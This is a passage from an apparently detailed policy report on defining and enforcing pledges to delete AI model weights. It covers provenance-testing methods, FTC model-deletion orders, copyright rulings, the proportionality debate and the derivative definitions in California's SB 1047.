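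How much of this loss customers should bear depends on why the model must be deleted. If the model can help someone build a weapon, a blameless customer's variant may be just as dangerous. If the developer broke a licence or failed to pay for its data, the case is stronger for letting customers keep what they made, or at least giving them time to replace it. Some laws have rules that depend on how much computation went into the fine-tuning, but that is a poor measure of how much a customer would lose.

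The developer can delete the variants on its own servers and ask its cloud partners to do the same, but it can't delete a variant that a customer has downloaded. Unless its contracts gave it the right to demand deletion, a pledge to delete downloaded variants would be one that only its customers could carry out.

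## How can anyone tell whether a given file is covered?

Suppose an inspector finds a 1 TB file with an uninformative name on the servers of a company that has promised to delete the trillion-parameter model. It could be an 8-bit copy, a merge of several customers' variants, or a different model that the company trained from scratch. The inspector could check whether the file's bits match the deleted file's, whether its weights are numerically close to the original's, or whether it behaves like the original. The inspector could also ask about the file's provenance, meaning how the company made it and from what. These four checks often give conflicting answers about whether the pledge covers the file.

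| Criterion | Files it identifies | Files it misses | Files it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Exact copies | Any copy that differs by even one bit | Practically none, apart from copies the holder may lawfully keep |
| Numerical closeness | Most quantized copies and fine-tuned variants | Reordered copies and many pruned ones | Unrelated models, if the comparison uses weights that are alike in most models |
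| Similar behaviour | Working copies in any format, even behind a paid service | Heavily retrained variants, and files that don't run alone | Independently trained models with similar abilities |
| Provenance | Anything made from the model, however altered | Files with missing or false records | Test reports, and models that keep almost nothing of the original |

### Identical bits

A typical hash is 256 bits long and has about 10^77 possible values, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. A match is therefore excellent evidence that the inspector has found an exact copy. This makes lists of hashes useful for finding serving copies and backups that a company has forgotten.

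A hash mismatch is weak evidence that a file holds a different model. Changing one of the 2 TB file's 16 trillion bits changes the hash, but it might only move a single weight from 0.600 to 0.604, which no user would notice. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. An order that identified the model only by its hash would let a company keep a copy that differed from the original by one bit.

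### Same function, different numbers

Every weight in a file can change place without any change in what the model computes. Take a tiny network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an output weight and adds these up. For an input of (1, 1):

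| Hidden unit | Input weights | Unit's value | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3, −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The output is 13. If the file lists all the input weights and then the output weights, it reads 1, 2, 3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 5. Listing the units in the order C, A, B gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, −1, 5, 2, 1. Each of the nine positions now holds a different number, but the output is still 6 + 2 + 5 = 13, and the two files give the same output for every other input too.

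Reordering the units replaces the first layer W₁ with PW₁ and the second layer W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where P shuffles them and Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives the same rule for networks with any number of layers. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) traces the observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen and notes that similar reorderings work for the attention heads of language models.

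Three units have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orderings. A layer with h units has h! (h × (h − 1) × … × 1), so for 8,192 units the number of orderings has about 28,500 digits. In a model with 32 such layers, each can be reordered independently, so the total number of orderings has more than 900,000 digits. No list could include a hash for every ordering. In a real model, adding numbers in a different order might change the rounding and so alter an output very slightly.

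Reordering also defeats a position-by-position comparison of two files, unless software first works out which units correspond. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents three algorithms for doing this, developed for merging models. They could align two image classifiers that had started from different random weights, well enough that blends of the two worked about as well as the originals. Alignment can therefore make unrelated models look more alike, so a similarity score needs to be judged against the scores of pairs of models known to be unrelated.

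### How close is close enough?

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how close two lists of weights are. If the lists are pictured as arrows, it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a free tool for tracing a model's origins, gave a score of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and the 16-bit original. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, so its origin was still clear after quantization.

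The measure is worse at telling related files apart. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned variant of Meta's Llama 2 7B, scored 0.9998 against its base model, higher than the 4-bit Mistral copy scored against its original. The tool identified the right base model but classified the variant as a quantized copy. An order that covered quantized copies but exempted customers' variants would need another way to tell them apart.

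Similar weights can also lead to a false accusation. On 30 December 2025, the South Korean startup Upstage released Solar-Open-100B, a model it had built for a government programme to develop independent Korean models. The Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) recounts that the head of another startup accused Upstage of copying and fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. He had found a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the weights of the two models' normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between other layers. He expected about 0.38 for independent models. Upstage replied that other models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, also scored about 0.99 in such comparisons.

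The scores are high because normalisation weights start near 1 and stay there. For example, (1.1, 0.9, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though they differ from 1 in different positions. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the Pearson correlation, which is 0 here and was also close to 0 for the two disputed models. The accuser's report has since disappeared. Lee's *업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박…"처음부터 설계"* reports that the accuser went on to argue that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code, which is a different accusation.

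Pruning causes the opposite error by making a derived file look unrelated to the original. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared pruned versions of Llama 2 7B with the original and found direct cosine similarity close to zero. A variant of the measure meant to withstand reordering stayed below 0.58. A pledge that relied on either score could therefore exempt pruned files, even though they are valuable to the holder.

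### Testing for a common origin

A better test compares how similar two files are with how similar they would be if they were unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training began from separately drawn random weights, and uses reordering to measure chance similarity. Random starting weights come in no particular order, so ordinary training was just as likely to produce a reordered version of a model as the actual one. One of the paper's tests compares 99 reordered versions of the first model with the second. If the actual version matches the second model better than all 99 do, the p-value is 0.01, because independent models would produce that result only once in a hundred times.

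They tried this and two faster tests on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The tests detected all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the original training budget. With a p-value threshold of 0.05, an inspector would wrongly link about one unrelated pair in 20, or seven of the 141 here. But the faster tests gave related pairs p-values below 10^-300, so the threshold can be far stricter.

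These tests assume that nobody reordered a model's hidden units after training it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test, which pairs up hidden units that respond alike to the same inputs. It still linked a Llama 2 variant to its base after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward blocks with a newly trained one. It also worked on pruned models, and showed which layers Meta had probably kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

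This more robust test has no guaranteed error rate. The researchers checked it on two models they had trained on the same data, starting from different random weights. At four points in training, the test gave values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027, so a threshold of 0.05 would have wrongly linked the models once. Related pairs again scored far below 0.027, so a stricter threshold would easily separate them from this unrelated pair.

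None of Zhu and colleagues' tests can distinguish a parent from a sibling. If a court ordered a company to delete a variant that it fine-tuned on stolen data, but not the base or the other variants, the tests would link the base and the other variants to the forbidden one because they all have a common origin.

The tests also require the weights of both models, so an inspector can't run them once one model has been deleted. A tool by Bin Adil and Aamir might solve this problem. It samples 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model and condenses the sample into a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB. An inspector could take a fingerprint before the deletion and compare other files with it afterwards, unless the pledge also required destroying everything derived from the model.

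### Comparing behaviour

If a company offers a model only as a paid service, outsiders can see its answers but not its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works in this situation. It sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, to possible parents and to a set of control models, and counts how often each one produces the same next token as the suspect. If a possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every other model does, that is evidence that the suspect was derived from it.

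The researchers tried it on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters from the sharing site Hugging Face. The table compares their results with those of the tests that use weights.

| Test | Access needed | Tested on | Related models found | Errors against unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Full weights of both models | 210 pairs from 21 models | 69 of 69 pairs | Depends on the threshold |
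| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 prompts | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of the links it reports are wrong |

Using more prompts doesn't remove the errors. On the larger of the two collections of models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of links that were correct from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test starts to pick up real similarities between models that have no common origin. For example, two medical models trained separately on similar data may well give similar answers.

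The choice of control models matters even more. When the test used only four randomly chosen controls for the same varied collection, over 90% of the links it reported were wrong. If the suspect is a coding model and none of the controls can code, its resemblance to another coding model will look suspicious. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, almost all the reported links were correct. They assumed that nobody had tried to disguise a model's behaviour.

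Comparing models' outputs can mislead about whether one was made from another. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-token predictions were from Llama 2's. Code Llama, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 for code, was further away than the original Llama and Amber, which each began from their own random weights.

Behaviour is therefore too broad a criterion for a pledge about a particular model, and it also misses some of that model's descendants. It would suit a ban on a capability better, because it can identify an equally dangerous model from another source.

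### Longer training, mixtures and family trees

Researchers are still looking for traces of a model's origin that survive further training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which descendants of one base model and models with a different origin were trained further on the same new text. Several existing fingerprints mostly reflected how similar the training text was, so a large change of subject could hide a true relationship. The paper's own method, which looks for biases from a model's random starting weights, identified the true descendants whether the new text was children's stories or computer code. The experiments included Llama 2 variants with up to 500 billion tokens of further training.

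Merged models are a different problem because they have several parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate how much each parent contributed. For one public merge of three related variants, it estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in the published recipe. But it did not certify that the model was a merge, partly because two of the parents were so alike. The tool also needs a list of possible parents. When its developers left a model's true parent off the list, it gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, so an inspector who suspected the wrong models could get a precise but meaningless answer.

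Other work tries to reconstruct whole families of models. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use patterns in the weights to infer which model came from which, because the descriptions that developers publish are often inaccurate. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) doesn't need the weights, and instead uses the probabilities that models assign to given texts. It relies on the finding that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's fit to the parent's training examples, and tests the approach on 25 family trees. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of models, rather than a single parent, that should contain all the true relatives with at least a chosen level of confidence. Such a set would help an inspector decide where to look next, but a court would still need to establish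 which member of it the company had used.

Even low error rates become a problem in a wide search. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false links among 107 unrelated pairs, but a true error rate of almost 3% could produce the same result. They put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million. If an inspector compared a deleted model with all of them, an error rate of 1% would produce about 29,000 false links. The tool's developers don't treat a match as proof, only as a sign that the weights are statistically consistent with derivation from a particular model.

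### Why provenance isn't always in the weights

A model's weights don't contain a full record of how the model was made. Training averages the gradients from a batch of examples before updating a weight. A batch with gradients of 1 and 3 leads to the same update as one with gradients of 2 and 2, so nobody could tell from the new weight which batch was used.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model. Under one common definition, a model has unlearned the data if its weights are close to those of a model retrained without that data. The paper shows that different datasets can produce the same model, so a company could satisfy the definition without changing its model, by pointing to a dataset that lacks the disputed examples but would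 have produced the same weights. The paper concludes that an auditor can check only whether the company used a particular procedure, designed in advance to allow outside scrutiny.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that comparison with a retrained model is generally impossible to audit, but proposes a condition on the model's outputs that an auditor can test statistically. This might be enough for someone who only wants their data to stop influencing the answers. It wouldn't help a licensor find out whether a rival's file came from the licensor's model, since that depends on the file's history.

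Matthew Skala's essay *What Colour are your bits?* (2004) explains why lawyers and programmers often disagree about such questions. Skala borrows the idea of Colour from Paranoia, a game in which everything has a colour-coded security level. In law, a file's Colour depends on where it came from and what its holder may do with it, so nobody can see it by examining the bits. Skala's example is a friend who recorded John Cage's silent composition *4'33"* as an MP3. When others suggested that the friend could have compressed a file of zeroes, he objected that this wouldn't have been a performance of the piece, because Cage's rules require the performer to make the silence in a certain way.

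Two copies of a model can have the same hash even though only one is covered. If a court lets an escrow agent keep one copy as evidence and orders the developer to delete another, only the developer's copy violates the order. A descendant that has been quantized, reordered and merged may look nothing like the original it came from. A criterion based on provenance can handle both cases, as long as someone has reliable records.

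Upstage defended itself with such records, publishing intermediate checkpoints of Solar-Open-100B and a graph of the loss during training. These are better evidence of a training history than a similarity score for the finished weights, but most model owners can't or don't offer anything comparable. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. A pledge that relied on provenance would be hard to enforce against a company that kept no records, unless the company had to explain where a suspicious file came from.

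Covering "everything derived from" a model is also difficult because provenance has no natural stopping point. A second model trained on the first one's answers derives from it too, although the two share no weights and tests of common origin would classify them as independent. A file's history can show a connection, but someone still has to decide which connections matter.

### Encrypted and divided files

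Encryption defeats every test based on a file's content, because an encrypted copy has a different hash and looks random, though anyone with the key can restore the model. Someone can also split a file into parts that reveal nothing about it individually but restore it exactly when combined, so an inspector who examined each part separately would find no model, however good the tests were.

A definition therefore has to account for what the holder could obtain by combining several items. The same test settles more ordinary cases, such as an old checkpoint with a full set of later patches, or an adapter whose base model anyone can download. The definition also has to include items that other people hold for the company. If one subsidiary has an encrypted copy and another has the key, the group has a usable model even though neither subsidiary has one alone.

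The definition also needs a limit on effort, because a company with enough chips and text could eventually train a similar model from scratch. Decrypting a backup takes almost no computation compared with training, so the backup and its key together should clearly count. The key may be only 32 bytes long and contain nothing the model learned, but it matters as long as a copy it can unlock still exists.

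## What have regulators and courts ordered companies to delete?

The best-known orders to delete models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and privacy law. In each case, the FTC alleged that a company had mishandled people's data. Deleting only the data would have let the company keep whatever it had built with that data, so the FTC required the company to delete both. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

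These orders start with unlawful data and cover the models a company made from it, whereas a pledge about weights starts with one model and covers its copies and descendants. The orders' wording is still relevant to a pledge because companies have had to swear that they complied with it, and small differences between orders change which files a company must delete.

### Six orders compared

The oldest order also has the broadest wording. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about Facebook users and their friends through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from it. That would cover a model, but also a spreadsheet of voter scores or a slide summarising them. The company had ten days to comply, although the order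 took effect only on the 60th day after the FTC served it. Cambridge Analytica never filed an opposition, according to an accompanying FTC opinion, so nobody argued about what the wording meant.

Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and developed face recognition. The FTC's 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the company defines "Affected Work Product" as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. Face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe a face, are a separate category. Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who consented, but the definition of Affected Work Product has no such exception. Read literally, it covers a model trained only on photos of people who later consented.

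According to the law firm Mintz, Everalbum (by then called Paravision) reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the Affected Work Product. The order still applied after the name change because it binds Everalbum under both names, along with its successors.

The FTC used the same formula for Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) quotes a definition covering models developed using any personal information collected from children through the Kurbo program. The FTC's announcement (2022) describes the deletion duty more narrowly, as applying to work product that used illegally collected data. It dates the court's approval to 3 March 2022.

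The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), in the case against the education platform Edmodo, limits its definition of Affected Work Product to models developed using children's data that Edmodo collected without authorization from a parent or school. The definition also excludes services for foreign government customers, so the order would not cover a model trained only on data from a foreign ministry's pupils. The court's copy, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), has the same definition.

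The order against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, has the narrowest definition of the six. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) applies only to models that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as developed from the review and annotation of certain recordings made before March 2018. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive explained why in a sworn statement.

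The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires it to delete photos and videos connected with those systems and any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them in whole or in part.

| Company | What must go, besides the original data | Deadline for models | What narrows the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Any information or work product that came partly from the data | 10 days after the order takes effect | Legal duties to keep material |
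| Everalbum | Models and algorithms developed partly using the data, and some face embeddings | 90 days | Legal duties to keep material |
| Kurbo and WW | Models and algorithms developed partly using the data | 90 days | Only children's data from the Kurbo program |
| Edmodo | Models and algorithms developed partly using the data | 90 days | Only data collected without authorization; legal duties to keep material |
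| Ring | Identifiable models and algorithms, and face embeddings | 90 days | Technical infeasibility; models Ring can't reasonably identify |
| Rite Aid | Data, models and algorithms derived partly from the images | 45 days | Laws that prohibit deletion |

All six companies had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, which gives executives a personal reason to take it seriously. But what a company means when it swears that "all Affected Work Product" is gone depends on how it read the definition. The Everalbum, Edmodo and Rite Aid orders don't require the companies to list the models they deleted.

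The FTC doesn't always require companies to delete existing models. In its case over Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the proposed order required Amazon to delete certain recordings and location data and barred it from using them to train algorithms, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023). A ban on future training doesn't by itself remove models already trained on the data.

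### Which files the definitions reach

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model had added an unlawful dataset to its training text after training on 80% of the tokens. Every later checkpoint and the finished weights would be models developed partly using that data. A quantized copy or a merged variant would count too, since none of the six definitions depends on a file's format or precision.

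The checkpoints from before that point would not count, so the developer could resume training from the last one on other text and get a comparable model with about 20% of the original computation. That would resolve a complaint about data, but the developer would still have a model with the capabilities a government fears.

If a company trained an adapter on unlawful data and left the base model unchanged, a deletion order would require it to delete the adapter but let it keep the base. With a pledge to delete the base model, it is unclear whether the company must delete the adapter too.

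Master weights are a model whatever the company calls them, but the optimizer state is a harder case. Adam's running averages are not a model or an algorithm in the ordinary sense, so the definition in the Everalbum order might not cover them, though "any information" in the Cambridge Analytica order clearly would.

The Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Edmodo orders make no exception for backups, though other legal documents often do. The protective order in *Haptix Solutions LLC v. Microsoft Corporation*, published by Justia, requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to return or destroy confidential documents within 60 days, but exempts disaster-recovery and archive systems. A company that keeps monthly backups for a year could leave the documents in those backups under the Haptix order, but under Everalbum's order it would have to remove the model from them within 90 days. Ring might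 argue that removing one file from a locked backup is technically infeasible, since its order doesn't define that phrase.

It is least certain whether the orders cover later models. A new version that starts from the old weights was presumably developed partly using the same data. If the company instead trained a new model only on the old one's answers, it used the data indirectly, which "originated, in whole or in part" covers more clearly than "developed using" does. Five of the companies settled and the sixth didn't contest its case, so no court ruled on this point in any of the six cases.

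Ring's definition depends on what the company knows. Ring must delete a model if its records connect the model to the old recordings, but may keep it if nobody can reasonably tell. This is fair to a company whose engineers left years ago, but it rewards poor record-keeping. A weights pledge that covered only "identifiable" descendants would have the same weakness.

Some of the orders also ban companies from benefiting from the data they must delete. Edmodo may not use or benefit from children's data that lacks authorization, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) lists a similar ban for Kurbo and WW. Cambridge Analytica may not receive any benefit from the data or from information that originated in it. These bans would arguably apply if someone restored a forgotten model from a backup and used it, even if the deletion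 clause didn't.

### What carries over to a pledge about weights

A drafter can't just replace "data" with "model" in these definitions, because people develop things with a working model in many more ways than they do with a folder of photographs. Rite Aid's formula, "any data, models, or algorithms derived" from the model, would be too broad for the same reason that "everything derived from it" is. Everalbum's formula would leave out the model's answers but would still cover software that engineers had written with the model's help.

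The orders' procedural terms suit a weights pledge better. Everalbum and Edmodo may keep material that a law, a court order or the rules on evidence require them to keep, but they must describe it and name the obligation. Within 30 days after the obligation ends, they must swear that they have deleted that material too. A weights pledge could use these terms almost unchanged to deal with litigation holds.

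The same exception lets the company disclose the retained material "as requested by a government agency", even if the agency has no power to compel disclosure. That may be harmless in a privacy order, but in a pledge between two states to keep a dangerous model from spreading, it would let a developer give the weights to any agency that asked.

The orders also expire. Cambridge Analytica's ends in November 2039 and Everalbum's 20 years after the FTC issued it, or later if the FTC goes to court over a violation. An old face-recognition model will probably be worthless by then, but a model that could help someone make a weapon might still be useful, particularly since the hardware needed to run it would be much cheaper.

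### Copies and models in other hands

These orders bind the company, its staff and agents, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who has notice of the order. A contractor that knowingly hid a copy for Everalbum would probably violate Everalbum's order, but a customer that had bought a copy earlier and kept it for its own purposes probably wouldn't. The order doesn't require Everalbum to contact such customers.

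Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone it had shared the data with, or anything that originated from the data. That would help the FTC pursue the recipients, but the order doesn't require the company to ask them to delete anything. In separate settlements with the FTC, Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, agreed to destroy the data and algorithms derived from it.

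The Rite Aid order imposes the most extensive duties towards third parties. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify the third parties that received the images or any models derived from them, send each one the complaint and the order, instruct it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid then had ten days to forward each reply to the FTC. But the order gives Rite Aid no power to make recipients comply. It also exempts government entities, so Rite Aid did not have to contact a police force that had received the images, and the force could keep them.

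In 2026, the facial-recognition company Clarifai deleted its models, although the FTC's proposed order in the case was directed at the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match Group. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos in 2014, against its own privacy policy. The proposed order, announced on 30 March 2026, prohibits OkCupid and Match Group from misrepresenting their data practices. It doesn't include a fine, and the FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

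Clarifai certified its deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with third parties. Going by The Next Web's account, the FTC did not order Clarifai to delete a model. No published definition specified which of Clarifai's models counted as trained on the photos, and nobody outside the company seems to know whether other models derived from them still exist elsewhere.

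In January 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model built with data from another payment service, Kakao Pay. The model scored customers for Apple on how likely they were to lack the money for a purchase. The commission also fined Kakao Pay, which had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without their consent. The order to destroy the model was easier to apply than one against a general-purpose model would be, because the model had a single purpose and came from a known set of data.

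### Copyright and the destruction of copies

None of these orders concerned a large generative model, but copyright law may offer another route to deleting one. Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act allows a court, in its final judgment, to order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that could be used to reproduce them.

A publisher could therefore argue either that the weights are a copy of its articles or that they are like a printing plate, because a model can reproduce articles it has memorised. The New York Times asked for the destruction of models and training sets in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. A publisher that won on either argument might still not get the model destroyed, because under the law a court "may" order destruction but doesn't have to.

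The largest copyright settlement in the field, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, doesn't require the company to destroy any model. Authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated ones was not. The settlement, which the court approved in July 2026, requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from those files. Under the FTC's usual formula, Anthropic would also have had to destroy any model trained on the files.

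A duty to destroy "copies" could cover weights only if weights count as copies of the works used in training, and courts in Munich and London ruled differently on that question within a week. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, for lack of evidence that it took place in the UK, and argued that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy. But she held that the weights were not one, because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, even though Stability AI had trained the model on such works.

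On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI. OpenAI's models had output the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the weights counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though they existed there only as numerical values spread across many parameters.

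The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had evidence that particular texts appeared nearly word for word in the output, while the evidence before the London judge indicated that the model did not contain the photographs. Both are first-instance judgments. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to take its point to the Court of Appeal, and the Munich ruling was also open to appeal.

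If the Munich approach prevails, the test will apply separately to each song and each file. A 4-bit copy that could still output the lyrics would be a reproduction of them, but a heavily pruned version might still contain one song and not another. A developer might also be able to comply by retraining the model until it no longer output the lyrics, which would satisfy GEMA but not someone who wanted the whole model deleted. Conversely, a ruling that weights are not a copy of the training data wouldn't affect a pledge about weights, which depends on whether one file of weights is a copy of another.

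### The dispute over proportionality

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that model deletion can be a grossly disproportionate penalty. The usual wording, "in whole or in part", covers a model if any unlawful data went into it, however little that data contributed. Suppose the trillion-parameter model's training text included one unlawful page of 500 tokens. That page would be one part in 30 billion of the text, and a single chip would have trained on it in less than half a second. The company would still have to delete the whole model, which took 10,000 chips 13 days to train.

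Model deletion grew out of equity, the part of the law in which judges tailor a remedy to the circumstances. He doesn't reject the remedy, but he wants courts to apply equity's traditional considerations: how much the company knew, how blameworthy it was, how the hardship on each side compares, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Resuming training from an early checkpoint might be enough.

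Defenders of deletion worry more about what a company keeps. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021) that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms developed with it. A company can still profit from breaking the law if the fine is less than the model is worth. In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), Tiffany Li adds that data leaves a lasting imprint on a model, which she calls an algorithmic shadow, so deleting the data alone doesn't undo the harm. She also warns that destroying models could seriously hurt small companies.

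Each side's argument fits a different kind of model. Alipay's scoring model existed because of data Alipay shouldn't have had, so deleting the model took away little that the company had earned honestly. Wilf-Townsend's worry applies more to a general-purpose model trained on trillions of tokens. But his approach would be hard to use for such a model, because a court would need to know how much one dataset contributed, and developers can't reliably measure that at this scale.

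In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company made it from deleting it because its use causes harm. Rite Aid's case had elements of both, because the complaint described in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* was about the company's facial-recognition practices, not only how it got the images. Lee points out that one organisation may supply the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth use it. Deleting a model in the middle of this chain can punish people who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital with its own fine-tuned variant, and barely affect the party at fault. She concludes that deletion is often an unsuitable remedy and that regulators need a wider range.

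Her argument is weaker against a pledge that exists because a model is dangerous, since innocent users' copies are dangerous too. But Wilf-Townsend's objection still applies once such a pledge extends to descendants. Someone may have averaged a hundred variants, with the forbidden one contributing a hundredth of the combined changes. A pledge that covers everything derived "in whole or in part" from the forbidden variant would include that mixture, and the mixture's owner could not argue that a hundredth was too little to matter.

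## How do laws, licences and draft treaties define a model and its derivatives?

The FTC used the phrase "in whole or in part", but lawmakers who regulate AI developers have mostly used numbers, such as the amount of computation used to change a model. Some licences are broader still, covering models that share no weights with the licensed one. Most of these texts don't require anyone to delete anything. Definitions in safety laws help determine who must test a model, and those in export rules help determine who may receive it, so a definition that works well for either purpose can fail in a pledge to delete or not transfer weights.

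### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harms. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. That is about 22 times the computation behind the trillion-parameter example. It also applied to a "covered model derivative", which could be any of four things:

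- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy that someone fine-tuned with at most 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

If the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations or more and cost over $10 million, the result was a new covered model, and whoever made it took on a developer's duties.

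The first two items would cover serving copies, backups and probably quantized copies. The bill defined a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, so a 4-bit copy that was slightly worse would count as modified, and one with no noticeable change would presumably count as unmodified. An adapter or a patch stored alone is not a copy of the model, so it would probably fall outside all four items.

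The third item leaves out fine-tuning that costs $10 million or less. If each chip in the earlier examples costs $2.50 an hour, $10 million buys about 6 × 10^24 operations, more than the trillion-parameter model's entire training required. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would cost about $5. A customer could therefore remove a model's safety training cheaply, and the resulting variant wouldn't clearly be a derivative unless it also counted as a copy combined with other software.

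This was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised the July 2024 version as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and mentioned no minimum cost. The blogger thezvi likewise explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that a model stopped being a derivative once its fine-tuning reached that amount. But the legal blog Inside Global Tech read the final text as covering only models fine-tuned with *at least* that amount, which reverses the limit. If the bill had become law, a court might have had to decide which reading was right.

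An earlier amendment, which thezvi quotes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, made the limit relative. A model stopped being a derivative once its fine-tuning took more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. For the trillion-parameter model, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The later fixed limit is almost seven times the computation used to train that model.

Either limit would be dangerous in a deletion pledge, because a company could keep a forbidden model by training it for long enough. Llemma received 37.5% as much further training as Llama 2's original run, so it would not have counted as a derivative under the relative limit, although its weights can still be traced to Llama 2. The limit made sense in the bill, since someone who spends that much on a model should answer for its safety, but responsibility for a model can pass to someone new while most of the old weights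 remain in the file.

The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the operation of a covered model and every derivative the developer controlled. A stored copy isn't operating, so a developer could fully shut down a model without deleting it. The duty didn't cover variants that customers had downloaded, because the developer didn't control them.

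### Newer state laws

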